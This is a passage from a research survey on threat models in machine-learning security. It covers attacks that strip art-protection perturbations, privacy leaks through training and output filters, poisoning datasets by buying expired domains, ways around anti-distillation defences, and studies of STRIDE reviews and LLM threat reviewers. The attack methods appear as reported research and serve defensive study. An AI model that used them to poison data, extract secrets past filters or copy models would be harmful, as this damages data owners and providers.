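In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two other tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They trained a generator on 18 protected works by each of ten artists, then asked paid annotators to compare its pictures with imitations based on unprotected works. Annotators would prefer the pictures based on protected works half of the time if the protection made no difference, and almost never if it worked.

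The most effective single method added random noise to each protected work and then ran an ordinary program for enlarging pictures. Its median score was above 40% against each of the three tools. A forger who used a different standard training script, without trying to remove the protection, scored 30% against Glaze, although Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%.

These forgers did not need to wait, because their methods already existed when the tools came out. Glaze's and Mist's designers both claimed that their tools could withstand enlarging. Glaze's designers had tested a forger who compresses a picture before enlarging it, and Hönig and colleagues added noise instead of compressing it. A forger who cleans the pictures first was therefore within the threat model, but the stronger version of that forger was untested.

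Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which protects against these particular methods, but works that artists protected with earlier versions and already posted remain exposed. The study's main weakness is that its annotators were not artists. Most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to help show the limits of tools meant to protect them.

Forgers now need even less skill. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (2026), Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues gave protected pictures to general image models with prompts such as "Denoise this image". Their eight case studies covered six types of protection, and they didn't adapt the attack to any of them. The general models did better than the specialised attack in all four studies that included one. One of the specialised attacks was LightShed, which estimates the protective changes and subtracts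 them from the picture (*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, 2025).

More advanced models were better at removing protections, which supports the argument about waiting. But in at least half of the studies, Pleimling and colleagues reported the best of eight prompt combinations, so a forger would have to try several and judge the results. They also tried to build protections that accounted for their own attack, but both schemes failed.

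### Privacy guarantees that stop at the training program

The proof behind differential privacy compares two training sets that differ in one record, and it holds even if the attacker chose all the other records. For DP-SGD, the usual method of training with differential privacy, the proof covers the data that reach the training program. Developers often filter the data before that point and may also filter the model's output.

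Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, studied attackers who exploit the filters around a model. One common filter removes duplicates from the training data, because models are more likely to memorise items they see repeatedly. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain photograph is in the training set, and contributes a copy with a wrong label. If the photograph is there, a filter that deletes all copies of a duplicate also deletes the attacker's. Otherwise the attacker's copy stays, and the model learns the wrong label. The attacker can therefore tell whether the photograph was in the training set by checking whether the model learned that label.

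A filter that keeps one of the copies is harder to exploit, because the mislabelled copy survives half the time. If the filter also detects near-duplicates, the attacker can add several altered copies that each resemble the target but not one another. In the experiments, the filter treated two pictures as duplicates if their similarity was at least 0.9. Each altered copy had a similarity of 0.9 to the target but only $0.9^2 = 0.81$ to the other copies. The altered copies therefore all survive if the target is absent, but at most one survives if it is present.

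The table shows how many members of the training set each attack found at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

| What the filter does | Attacker adds | Found by a standard attack | Found through the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| deletes all copies | 1 copy | 2.7% | 98.0% |
| keeps one of several exact copies | 1 copy | 2.7% | 40.9% |
| keeps one of several near-copies | 8 near-copies | 2.9% | 90.4% |

Earlier researchers had suggested combining this kind of filter with differential privacy for extra protection. Debenedetti and colleagues tested the combination with 256 near-copies of one picture. Adding or removing the target changed 256 pictures in the filtered data, but DP-SGD's privacy calculation was based on a change of only one. When the calculation gave an $\varepsilon$ of 1, 1.5 or 3, the whole system's $\varepsilon$ was at least 7.5, 17 or 22, respectively. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%,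 an $\varepsilon$ of 7.5 puts the upper bound on an attacker's chance of finding a given member at about 181%, which is above 100% and so doesn't limit the attacker.

Output filters can leak even more. Some services block any reply that repeats a passage from the training data, so a passage that the service produces cannot have been in those data. To test a guess, the attacker repeats the guessed passage many times in the prompt, which would lead any capable model to continue the repetition. If the service doesn't, the filter has probably blocked it. Debenedetti and colleagues simulated this attack by adding 1,000 private cryptographic keys to a filter's list of forbidden text. By guessing one token at a time, they recovered about 90% of the keys, using about 340,000 queries on average. The leak came from the filter, so the model need not have memorised the keys, and training it with DP-SGD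 would not have prevented the leak.

That filter matched text exactly, while the one in GitHub's programming assistant Copilot seems to match it approximately. Debenedetti and colleagues used the Copilot filter only to work out that GitHub had last collected training data in October 2021.

The theorem about DP-SGD remains correct, but anyone who claims the same $\varepsilon$ for the whole system without analysing the filter has left out the attacker who exploits it. A correct guarantee for the system would have to cover the filter as well as the training. Debenedetti and colleagues still advise developers to remove duplicates, since leaving them in causes worse leaks.

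### Expired domains in web-scale training sets

Developers train image models on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web. Nobody can check that many by hand, but large models tolerate random errors well. Researchers had shown that deliberate errors do more damage, but they had mostly assumed that an attacker could insert them. That assumption could seem doubtful for an outsider, because the collections were so large and the pictures came from so many sites.

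*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheap way to poison training data. Many web-scale image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the domains have expired since the maintainers made the list. An attacker can buy an expired domain and replace its pictures for everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

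An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year. Newly published datasets were vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its pictures were on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it, and by then some of the domains they collected first had lapsed.

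Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded who requested the pictures. They could have poisoned more than 800 downloads, but sent only error messages. To measure the possible harm, they replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of trials. In a second test, more than 90% of attempts made a safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsuitable. The attacker couldn't change the captions, so the researchers picked pictures whose captions already suited the attack.

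Another version of the attack depends on timing. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, which developers use as training data. The snapshot program visits articles in a predictable order, so a vandal can change an article just before the program copies it. Even if editors soon undo the change, it stays in the snapshot.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack on two of the datasets and found none. They proposed that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Users can then discard any picture that doesn't match. Six of the datasets now include hashes, but a strict check also discards pictures that were changed for harmless reasons. Of 2.9 million pictures from one older dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched the originals, and websites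 had just resized or re-encoded many of the rest.

Most of the datasets were built without accounting for an attacker who buys expired domains. Two older ones, FaceScrub and PubFig, included hashes, but nearly all the download programs that people wrote for them ignored the hashes. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the repair assumes the maintainers are honest and nobody has tampered with the list, so their threat model leaves out a malicious maintainer.

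### Antidistillation sampling

A competitor can buy access to a company's language model, send it many questions, and train another model on the replies. This is called distillation. The company's model is the teacher, and the competitor's model is the student. Replies that include step-by-step reasoning are especially useful for training the student.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed to alter the replies so that they harm a student but remain useful to customers. When the teacher chooses its next token, the probability of each candidate $x$ is proportional to

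$$\exp\left(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p_T(x) + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(x)\right)$$

Here $p_T(x)$ is the teacher's ordinary probability for the token, and $\tau$ controls how random the choice is. The score $\hat\Delta(x)$ estimates how much training on that token would harm a student's performance, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. The provider doesn't know what model the competitor has, so it calculates the score with a small substitute. It keeps two copies of the substitute, one slightly altered to make it worse at the task. A token gets a higher score when the worse copy gives it a higher probability than the other copy does.

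In a test on school mathematics problems, the teacher could still answer 70% correctly while the student became less accurate after training on its replies. Making the replies equally useless for training through ordinary random sampling reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%. The substitute and the student were different models, which suggests the defence doesn't require knowing the competitor's model.

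Savani and colleagues describe their threat model only as a student training on data from a teacher. They do not limit the number of queries or specify what the service lets users do.

### Query budget, data budget and interface

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that nobody can say whether such a defence works without this information. They describe the attacker by three items, $(Q, D, P)$:

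- $Q$, the query budget, is the total number of queries the attacker can send.
- $D$, the data budget, is the number of different prompts the attacker has.
- $P$, the interface profile, covers what the attacker can send besides the prompt, what the provider does to a reply before returning it, and whether the attacker receives only text or also token probabilities.

Everything the attacker does on their own computers is free, because the provider can't limit it.

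Most earlier work on stealing language models used a single budget, but good prompts are hard to collect, while repeating a query is easy. If the number of queries $Q$ is larger than the number of prompts $D$, the attacker can repeat questions that the teacher got wrong. If $Q$ is smaller, the attacker has to choose which questions to ask.

Libon and colleagues found that researchers had tested antidistillation sampling and several similar defences against the same attacker without defining it. This attacker sends each prompt once, receives plain text and trains on all of it without cleaning it. A benchmark study of such defences made the same assumptions, as did the evaluation of one other defence, except that its attacker also saw token probabilities. By the covering argument, an attacker who can send more queries or has more options covers this one. The published results therefore apply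 to an attacker weaker than many real competitors would be.

To see how much this matters, they repeated the original experiment with the same teacher, student and training method, using 5,231 mathematics problems as prompts and five strengths of the defence. The teacher remained at least 70% accurate at every strength.

They first kept the original budget and interface but cleaned the replies. The defence often makes the teacher repeat a meaningless word or line many times, and a simple program can delete the repetitions. This alone raised the student above its original accuracy at all five strengths of the defence. Retrying some failed questions and skipping others, within the same total number of queries, added little.

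Next they allowed more queries. At the three weakest settings, a student with at least $2D$ queries, or 10,462, almost reached the accuracy it would have had with an unprotected teacher.

Finally, Libon and colleagues tested prefilling, a feature of some services that lets the user write the beginning of the model's reply. They started every reply with the single token "First", which raised the student's accuracy by about another 5 percentage points at the same number of queries. The defence can most easily change the teacher's choice of token when several are about equally likely, and a fixed opening makes the following tokens more predictable.

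| Queries | Interface | What the attacker does | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,231 | text only | trains on the raw replies | worse than before training, at the stronger settings |
| 5,231 | text only | deletes repetitions | better than before training, at all five settings |
| 10,462 or more | text only | also repeats failed questions | almost full recovery at the three weakest settings |
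| up to 20,924 | text and prefilling | the same, starting each reply with "First" | almost full recovery at all five settings |

The attacker who deletes repetitions counts as untested, because this attacker needs no more access than the one in the original experiment. Those who send more queries or prefill replies count as omitted, because Savani and colleagues neither allowed nor excluded them. Providers can also turn off prefilling. DeepSeek offers it, while Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

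### The budget of a legitimate user

The objection that every defence fails against unlimited effort applies to the query budget too. Libon and colleagues respond with a "matched-utility budget", which they derive from the defence's own side effects. Antidistillation sampling makes the teacher wrong more often, so an honest customer also has to ask some questions again. If $N$ is the number of attempts such a customer needs to get a correct answer, the attacker should be allowed

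$$Q = D \times \mathbb{E}[N]$$

Suppose for simplicity that every attempt has a 70% chance of being right. A customer then needs $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ attempts on average, which gives the attacker about 7,470 queries for 5,231 prompts. In reality, some questions are much harder and need many more attempts. A stronger defence causes more mistakes, so the attacker gets a larger query budget.

With this budget, the student recovered almost completely at the stronger settings, where the defence should have worked best. Libon and colleagues estimated these results from their fixed-budget tests and did not test the matched budget separately. They also counted only questions that the teacher solved within 16 attempts, so the true budget would be larger.

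This answers the objection well, since a provider that refused the extra queries would also refuse them to its customers. But it works only if people can recognise a wrong answer. The mathematics problems came with solutions, whereas a competitor collecting legal advice or essays would often not know which replies to request again. A provider may also notice one customer sending thousands of unrelated problems and block the account before it reaches the budget.

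### Further training after distillation

Libon and colleagues' rule that local computation is free also permits a competitor to continue training the student after distillation. Their experiments didn't test such an attacker, but *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) did. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answer that turn out to be correct. AI companies commonly use reinforcement learning after distillation, and Javaheri and colleagues found that combining the two worked better than using either alone.

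Antidistillation sampling, tested at three strengths, reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original level. The students did worse than normal immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning, those from the two weaker settings were almost as accurate as a student with an unprotected teacher. They were better than a student that had only had reinforcement learning, so the competitor still gained from copying. The damage lasted only at the strongest setting, where the teacher would be of little use to customers.

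The same approach worked against a defence already in commercial use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show users a summary of a model's reasoning and hide the full version. Javaheri and colleagues gave the summaries and final answers to a weak model, which expanded them into plausible reasoning, and then trained a student model on the result. After reinforcement learning, the student did about as well as one trained on the real hidden reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5 mini. They could not make this comparison for Google's Gemini because they did not have its hidden reasoning. All their students were small, with at most 3 billion parameters for those that went through both kinds of training, and they tested only mathematics. A competitor would probably train a much larger model on a wider range of tasks.

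Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any defence that works on one reply at a time can stop distillation across all subjects. A proof clear enough to help a mathematician will also help a student model. They think providers should look for patterns across many queries, although attackers make this difficult by using multiple accounts in different places. A provider can also refuse a whole subject. Anthropic blocks cybersecurity questions to Claude Fable 5, which reportedly stopped a rival trying to copy the model's skills in that area.

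## Controlled studies of whether threat modelling finds what is missing

A systematic review might have revealed the cheating server or the lying accuser before anyone published the attack. To find out, researchers have to give people a system, let them look for threats, and compare the results with a list of the threats that apply. Software-engineering researchers have done this several times, mostly with students using STRIDE. They mainly measure precision, the share of reported threats that are valid, and recall, the share of known threats that people found. A review meant to reveal missing attackers needs high recall.

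### Students analysing a publishing system

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) observed 57 master's students in computer science. The students worked in teams on a system for newspaper publishers to produce and sell digital editions. They had attended lectures on STRIDE, had a catalogue of typical threats, and knew to consider both insiders and outsiders. Two experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied to the system and checked each team's report against them.

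In the first two years of the study, 41 students in 10 teams analysed a version of the system without security controls. On average, 81% of the threats a team listed were valid (precision), but the team found only 36% of the threats that applied to the system (recall). The teams identified 1.8 valid threats per hour, excluding write-up time. In the third year, the other 16 students analysed a larger design with logins and permissions. Their precision was 76%, their recall was 31%, and they identified 0.5 valid threats per hour.

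Results varied widely around the averages. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Half of the ten teams found a quarter or less of the threats. Teams that spent more time did not find more threats.

The students also seemed unaware of how much they had missed. They rated every step of the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and Scandariato and colleagues got the same impression when discussing the results with the students at the final exams. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more of them. A research team that has filled in every cell of a STRIDE table may therefore believe it is finished when most of the threats are still missing.

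STRIDE seemed to lead the four third-year teams to consider some new attackers. Before using it, they had written down security requirements for logins and permissions, and had considered only how users would prove their identity to the system. Afterwards they often asked how the system would prove its identity to customers, so that nobody could run a fake version of it. Some also wanted to encrypt the stored data in case an insider got around the permissions. There were only four teams and no comparison group, so some of this may have come from looking at the system a second time.

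### Two versions of the method

STRIDE has two versions, in which the analyst examines either each element of the system diagram in turn or the interactions between elements, such as a sensor sending data to a gateway. In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) randomly assigned teams of master's students, 110 students in all, to one version or the other and had them analyse a home-monitoring system. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the experiment with 45 students, who worked mostly in pairs.

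| Study | Version | Teams | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | by element | 10 | 81% | 36% |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | by element | 4 | 76% | 31% |
| Tuma and Scandariato | by element | 14 | 60% | 62% |
| Tuma and Scandariato | by interaction | 13 | 60% | 49% |
| Mbaka and Tuma | by element | 12 | 40% | not measured |
| Mbaka and Tuma | by interaction | 10 | 43% | not measured |

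The difference in recall (62% versus 49%) was statistically significant, but the replication didn't measure recall, so nobody has confirmed it. The replication found no significant difference in precision or speed, but its estimates were too uncertain to show that the two versions perform equally well. Its pairs found five or six valid threats on average, compared with 12 to 14 for the larger teams in the original experiment, who also had twice as long. Some of the replication's low precision comes from strict marking. One pair listed 70 threats, and the researchers marked 63 wrong, largely because the pair had left out descriptions or assumptions.

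The 62% recall is much higher than the earlier 36%, but the studies used different systems and different editions of the method. Neither is high enough to treat a single review as complete.

Tuma and Scandariato also noticed that most teams correctly identified more threats from outsiders than from insiders, and that the insider threats they did list were often unrealistic. Teams did best with data that crossed a trust boundary and often made mistakes with data stores inside one. This pattern is worrying for machine learning, where the server operator, the labeller and the supplier of a base model all act from inside the system.

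### How much a second review adds

If one review finds 36% of the threats, an obvious remedy is to hold several. Suppose each review finds a share $r$, and that whether one review finds a threat has no bearing on whether another does. Then $n$ reviews together find

$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

With $r = 0.36$, two reviews would find about 59% of the threats and three would find about 74%. For the many teams that found only a quarter of the threats, two reviews would find about 44% and three about 58%.

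Scandariato and colleagues did not show that reviews are independent in this way. They looked for threats that teams repeatedly forgot in two of the six STRIDE categories, information disclosure and denial of service, and found none. One team missed only two threats, so students could find nearly everything on the list. But some threats may still have been much harder to find than others, which would be enough to make the calculation too optimistic.

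Let $p$ be the chance that a review finds a particular threat, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $p$ over all threats. The share that two separate reviews both miss is then

$$\overline{(1-p)^2} = (1-\bar p)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The variance is zero only if all threats are equally hard to find. Otherwise, two reviews miss more than the simple formula predicts. For example, suppose a review has a 72% chance of finding each threat in one half of the list and no chance of finding any in the other half. The average is still 36%, but two reviews find 46% of the threats, three find 49%, and no number of reviews will find more than half.

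An attacker that a whole research community has overlooked probably belongs in the second half of such a list, and more reviews by people with the same training would do little to reveal it.

### Practitioners at a vehicle manufacturer

Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, studied practitioners instead of students. Six experienced practitioners and one trainee, all from the automotive industry, analysed a design for updating a vehicle's software through a mobile app. A team of three used ordinary STRIDE, and a team of four used eSTRIDE, in which analysts first decide which assets matter most and then look for threats to those. Each team had two three-hour sessions.

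The STRIDE team found 12 valid threats and the eSTRIDE team 13, but only six of these were the same. The researchers had no complete list of threats, so they could not calculate recall. The overlap allows a rough estimate, similar to the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and catching a second sample. If the teams' findings were independent, the total would be about

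$$\frac{12 \times 13}{6} = 26$$

Together, the teams found 19 different threats, or about 73% of that estimate. If both teams tended to notice the same obvious threats, the true total is higher than the estimate and they found a smaller share of it.

The same calculation gives a different result for high-priority threats. The STRIDE team found four, and the eSTRIDE team found eight, including the same four. The estimated total is $4 \times 8 / 4 = 8$, which would mean that the two teams together had missed none. But a threat that neither team could think of doesn't affect the overlap, so this method can't detect it.

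For some of the threats it missed, the STRIDE team had looked at the relevant part of the diagram and dismissed the danger with a note such as "Repudiation is not a problem." It also listed 15 threats in too little detail for the researchers to judge. For instance, it wrote that somebody could hack the phone but did not say how. The eSTRIDE team spent more time working out whether and how each attack could succeed.

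Tuma and three of the other researchers had invented eSTRIDE. Each method was also used by just one team, so the result may reflect the people more than the method. A journal version by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), with two case studies, again reports that eSTRIDE users found about as many threats in the same time, but twice as many high-priority ones. Expertise had only a small effect on the quality of the results.

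### Assumptions that remove attackers

Reviewers can also identify an attacker and then exclude them. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined 640 assumptions written down in 96 threat models of the same service, which delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. Students wrote 91 of the threat models and experts wrote the other five.

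Assumptions were most often used to exclude threats, which was the purpose of 58% of the students' assumptions and 74% of the experts'. For example, "Encryption keys are stored safely" excludes every attacker who might steal a key. Excluding threats is normal, since nobody can analyse everything, but 70% of the students' assumptions and 58% of the experts' stated only a condition and not its effect on the threats. Anyone who later found that the keys were not stored safely would have to work out which threats to reconsider.

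Only about 4% of the assumptions explicitly mentioned an attacker's abilities or motives. Another 5% did so indirectly, for instance by assuming that employees choose passwords nobody can guess. People mostly wrote about the system, particularly the protections they assumed it had. Van Landuyt and Joosen recommend describing attackers and trusted parties explicitly and recording why each threat was excluded, so that a team can reconsider those exclusions when a trusted party turns out to be untrustworthy.

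They judged most of the assumptions plausible. Only 39 of the students' 602 assumptions and one of the experts' 38 were clearly implausible. One student assumed that delivery reports contain nothing useful to an attacker, although they reveal who received and read a document.

The exercise explains some of these results. It lasted two and a half hours, covered only four of the six STRIDE categories, and allowed participants to focus on threats from outside the trust boundary, so an employee who abuses the system was largely out of scope. The experts' figure comes from only five people. Still, similar habits would explain how a paper can omit an attacker without anyone deciding to do so. Researchers may take it for granted that the server is honest and never write this down.

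### Language models as reviewers

Language models could provide a cheap second review, and several groups have tested how well they list threats. The results depend heavily on the reference list of threats that the models' answers are compared with.

In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used two programs that other people had deliberately built with security holes for training. They gave diagrams and descriptions of the programs to ThreMoLIA, their own tool based on GPT-5, and to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which works from a fixed library of threats. An expert then checked which of the known holes each tool's list of threats covered.

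| Program | Tool | Known holes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud application | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 |
| Cloud application | Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 |
| Banking application | ThreMoLIA, diagram only | 46 of 63 |
| Banking application | ThreMoLIA, with some documentation | 54 of 63 |
| Banking application | ThreMoLIA, with more documentation | 52 of 63 |
| Banking application | ThreMoLIA, last two lists combined | 58 of 63 |
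| Banking application | Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 |

The banking application included an AI customer-support service with 10 known vulnerabilities. The best ThreMoLIA configurations found all 10. Microsoft's tool found none, and running it again would not have helped because it had missed the entire category. ThreMoLIA could draw on catalogues of attacks on AI systems, including MITRE ATLAS, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage came from the language model and how much from better catalogues.

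The combined list also provides a test of independence. The two ThreMoLIA configurations missed 9 and 11 of the 63 holes. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about

$$63 \times \frac{9}{63} \times \frac{11}{63} \approx 1.6$$

In fact, both lists missed the same five, so the second list helped, but less than the simple formula predicts. This is unsurprising, since both lists came from the same model and diagram. Reviews by different people might overlap less, but they could also miss the same things.

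Adamov and colleagues did not count false alarms when they scored ThreMoLIA, so a tool that produced a very long list of threats would have scored well. They changed the programs' names in case they were in GPT-5's training data, but the model may still have recognised the designs.

Language models do less well when the reference list comes from experts. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) took two systems with biometric login and compared 56 threat models from six tools with those of human novices and experts. The tools' lists somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially at finding the threats that experts find. Many of the security flaws in a training program are well known because its makers want students to learn about them, so a tool can score highly on those and still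 miss what an experienced attacker would try.

*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* (2025) tested the models o1, o3 and Sonnet on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models' lists lacked the depth and reliability of expert work, but they included some plausible threats not among the 745. Reference lists can therefore be incomplete, and a tool may get no credit for finding a real threat that the list omits.

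Combining several copies of a model may help. In *Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling*, Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise (2026) simulated a group session on privacy threats with language models and found that this could make the results more accurate and complete.

In other tests, models only sort threats that someone has already found into the STRIDE categories. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), the best accuracy on threats to 5G mobile networks was 72%. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested 52 configurations of eight models on the same kind of task. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not well enough for reliable use. A model that is bad at sorting could still be useful for suggesting attackers, since it makes little difference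 to a defence whether a forged watermark counts as spoofing or tampering.

In the workshop talk *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues question whether precision and recall are the right measures. For a login system based on face recognition, a traditional tool might report only that someone can spoof the user. A language model generated a threat that a designer can test, in which an attacker holds up a high-quality photograph or video of the user. But its list of threats also included an instruction to log every login attempt, which is a countermeasure.

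Someone also has to decide which suggested threats are real, and a language model might make this easier or harder. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, designed an experiment to test this. Participants see equal numbers of real and invented threats and have to tell them apart with a diagram, advice from GPT-3.5, both or neither. Mbaka and Tuma expect that people who trust the model's first answer will accept more of the invented threats. They piloted the design with 41 students before a planned study of professionals.

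### What the reference lists leave out

These studies are limited in what they can show about omitted attackers because the experimenters had to know the right answers in advance. This is perhaps a more serious problem than the most obvious limit, the use of students, since the practitioners in the vehicle study also missed threats that their colleagues found.

Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as missed if it was in the students' catalogue and applied to the system but did not appear in their report. The 36% recall therefore measures how well the students applied a list they had in front of them, and it leaves out any threat that the catalogue's writers never thought of. Tuma and Scandariato built a separate reference list for each team from that team's own diagram, so if a team forgot to draw someone, threats from that person did not count as missed. In both studies, recall for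 attackers that nobody had yet described could be much lower than the published figures.

The systems were also ordinary software, such as a publishing platform, a document service and a home-monitoring system. Engineers have decades of experience with how people attack such systems. The AI customer-support service was the closest any of these experiments came to machine learning, but it was part of a finished application, and the experiment tested whether a tool would find known vulnerabilities in it.

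None of the studies described here tested threat modelling on machine-learning research by asking people to review a proposed defence and checking whether they found the attacker who later broke it. The nearest study of researchers' own habits is *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (2025), which interviewed 23 researchers who study threats to particular groups of people and had published 246 papers on the subject between them. The interviews covered how they work but did not measure which threats they miss.

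Researchers could test threat modelling directly on defences that have already failed. For example, one group of reviewers could read the 2017 paper on secure aggregation and list attackers using STRIDE, while a second group read the same paper and listed them without any method. The researchers would then count how many people in each group thought of a server that sends different models to different users. The reviewers would need to know enough about machine learning to understand the paper, but they could not have heard of the attack. Language models would be harder to test this way, because their training data probably include both the defence and the paper that broke it.

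## What surveys and incidents show about real attackers

People who study deployed systems often complain that research papers assume attackers who are too strong or don't exist. If they are right, listing more attackers may only add more imaginary ones. The evidence comes from industry case studies, a survey of practitioners, and attacks that researchers and companies have recorded.

### Rules that fit no known attacker

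In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences against adversarial examples used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only within a small limit $\epsilon$. They looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need to make a change that nobody could notice, and found none.

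Real attackers work under different limits and don't always have to stay close to an original picture or message. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer can write a message from scratch as long as it still advertises the product. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can show the camera anything.

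Some papers justified the rules with an attacker who makes subtle changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that this attacker could knock the sign over, which is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Similarly, a driver who wants to avoid speeding fines can buy a clear spray meant to make the number plate unreadable in photographs, and doesn't need an adversarial plate.

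The same rules can make the attacker too weak. Gilmer and colleagues took a model that reads handwritten digits and had withstood many attacks within its limit, and changed the background pixels in the images by as much as they liked. The digits were still easy to read, but the model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle often worked too, with a median of six queries and no knowledge of the model.

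An attacker can even submit unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier, because they increase the error rate on ordinary pictures. Suppose a defence adds $c$ to that error rate and removes $b$ from the error rate on attacks, and a share $p$ of all inputs comes from attackers who follow the rules. The defence reduces the total number of errors only if

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

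If a defence lowers accuracy on clean inputs by 5 percentage points and raises it on attacked inputs by 45, it reduces total errors only when attackers supply more than 10% of the inputs. For one published defence that Gilmer and colleagues discuss, the threshold was 7.1%.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with part of this argument. He thought the number of errors mattered less than how easily an attacker could find and repeat them. The formula counts every error equally, so it undervalues a defence when the attacker needs only one success.

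### Three cases from industry

Apruzzese and colleagues describe how a spammer on Facebook has to get past four layers of defence, which check for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, unusual behaviour and, finally, forbidden content. Research papers usually attack a content classifier like those in the last layer. Facebook says that most violations that reach this layer are small in scale and come from real users.

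Many published attacks involve sending a model thousands of slightly different inputs and learning from each output. Facebook's first layer of spam defense blocks rapid automated queries, and a spammer who fails usually can't tell which layer was responsible. Facebook may ban the spammer, delete the post, present a puzzle to solve or do nothing for a while, and it can respond differently to identical posts. This account describes how the system works but gives no measurement of how often spammers get through.

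The second case concerns a commercial detector that examines pictures of web pages for signs of phishing, such as a copied company logo. In July 2022, the detector could not classify 9,174 pages with confidence and passed them to human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues went through about half of these to find 100 that could be adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as blurring the logo (23 pages), cropping it (20) or leaving out the company's name (16), and one page misspelled "Password" as "Passwrd".

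Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone calculated gradients to make these pages, but they can't rule it out, because they can't tell from a finished page how its maker chose the changes. The sample also includes only pages that made the detector uncertain. A page that fooled it completely would never have reached the analysts, so the sample may leave out the more skilful attackers.

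The third case is a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector. The organisers ranked them partly by the number of queries they used, which research papers often treat as a measure of an attacker's effort. The winners needed 320 queries, the third-placed team 608 and the fourth-placed team 9,982.

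By measures other than query count, the winners' attack took a lot of effort. Two people finished it on the last of the contest's 42 days, while one person finished the third-placed entry on day 12. The fourth-placed team probably automated its queries and spent little human effort. The winners had waited to see how others did, so 42 days overstates their work, but they also relied on detailed knowledge of web pages, which a query count doesn't measure. A defence that limits queries would have hindered the fourth-placed team far more than the winners.

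### What companies let outsiders do

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who build AI systems what access outsiders had to those systems. The largest group, 32.8%, let outsiders query the model and see its outputs. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access to the model, its inputs, its outputs or the training data. Only 4.1% gave outsiders both the model and the ability to submit inputs, the two kinds of access that an attacker with full knowledge of the model would need.

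Grosse and colleagues then compared the number of queries that outsiders could send with the number that published attacks use:

| Queries | Evasion papers | Model-copying papers | Respondents who allow this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 36.5% |
| under 100 | 2 | 5 | about 16% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| over 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| unlimited | – | – | about 16% |

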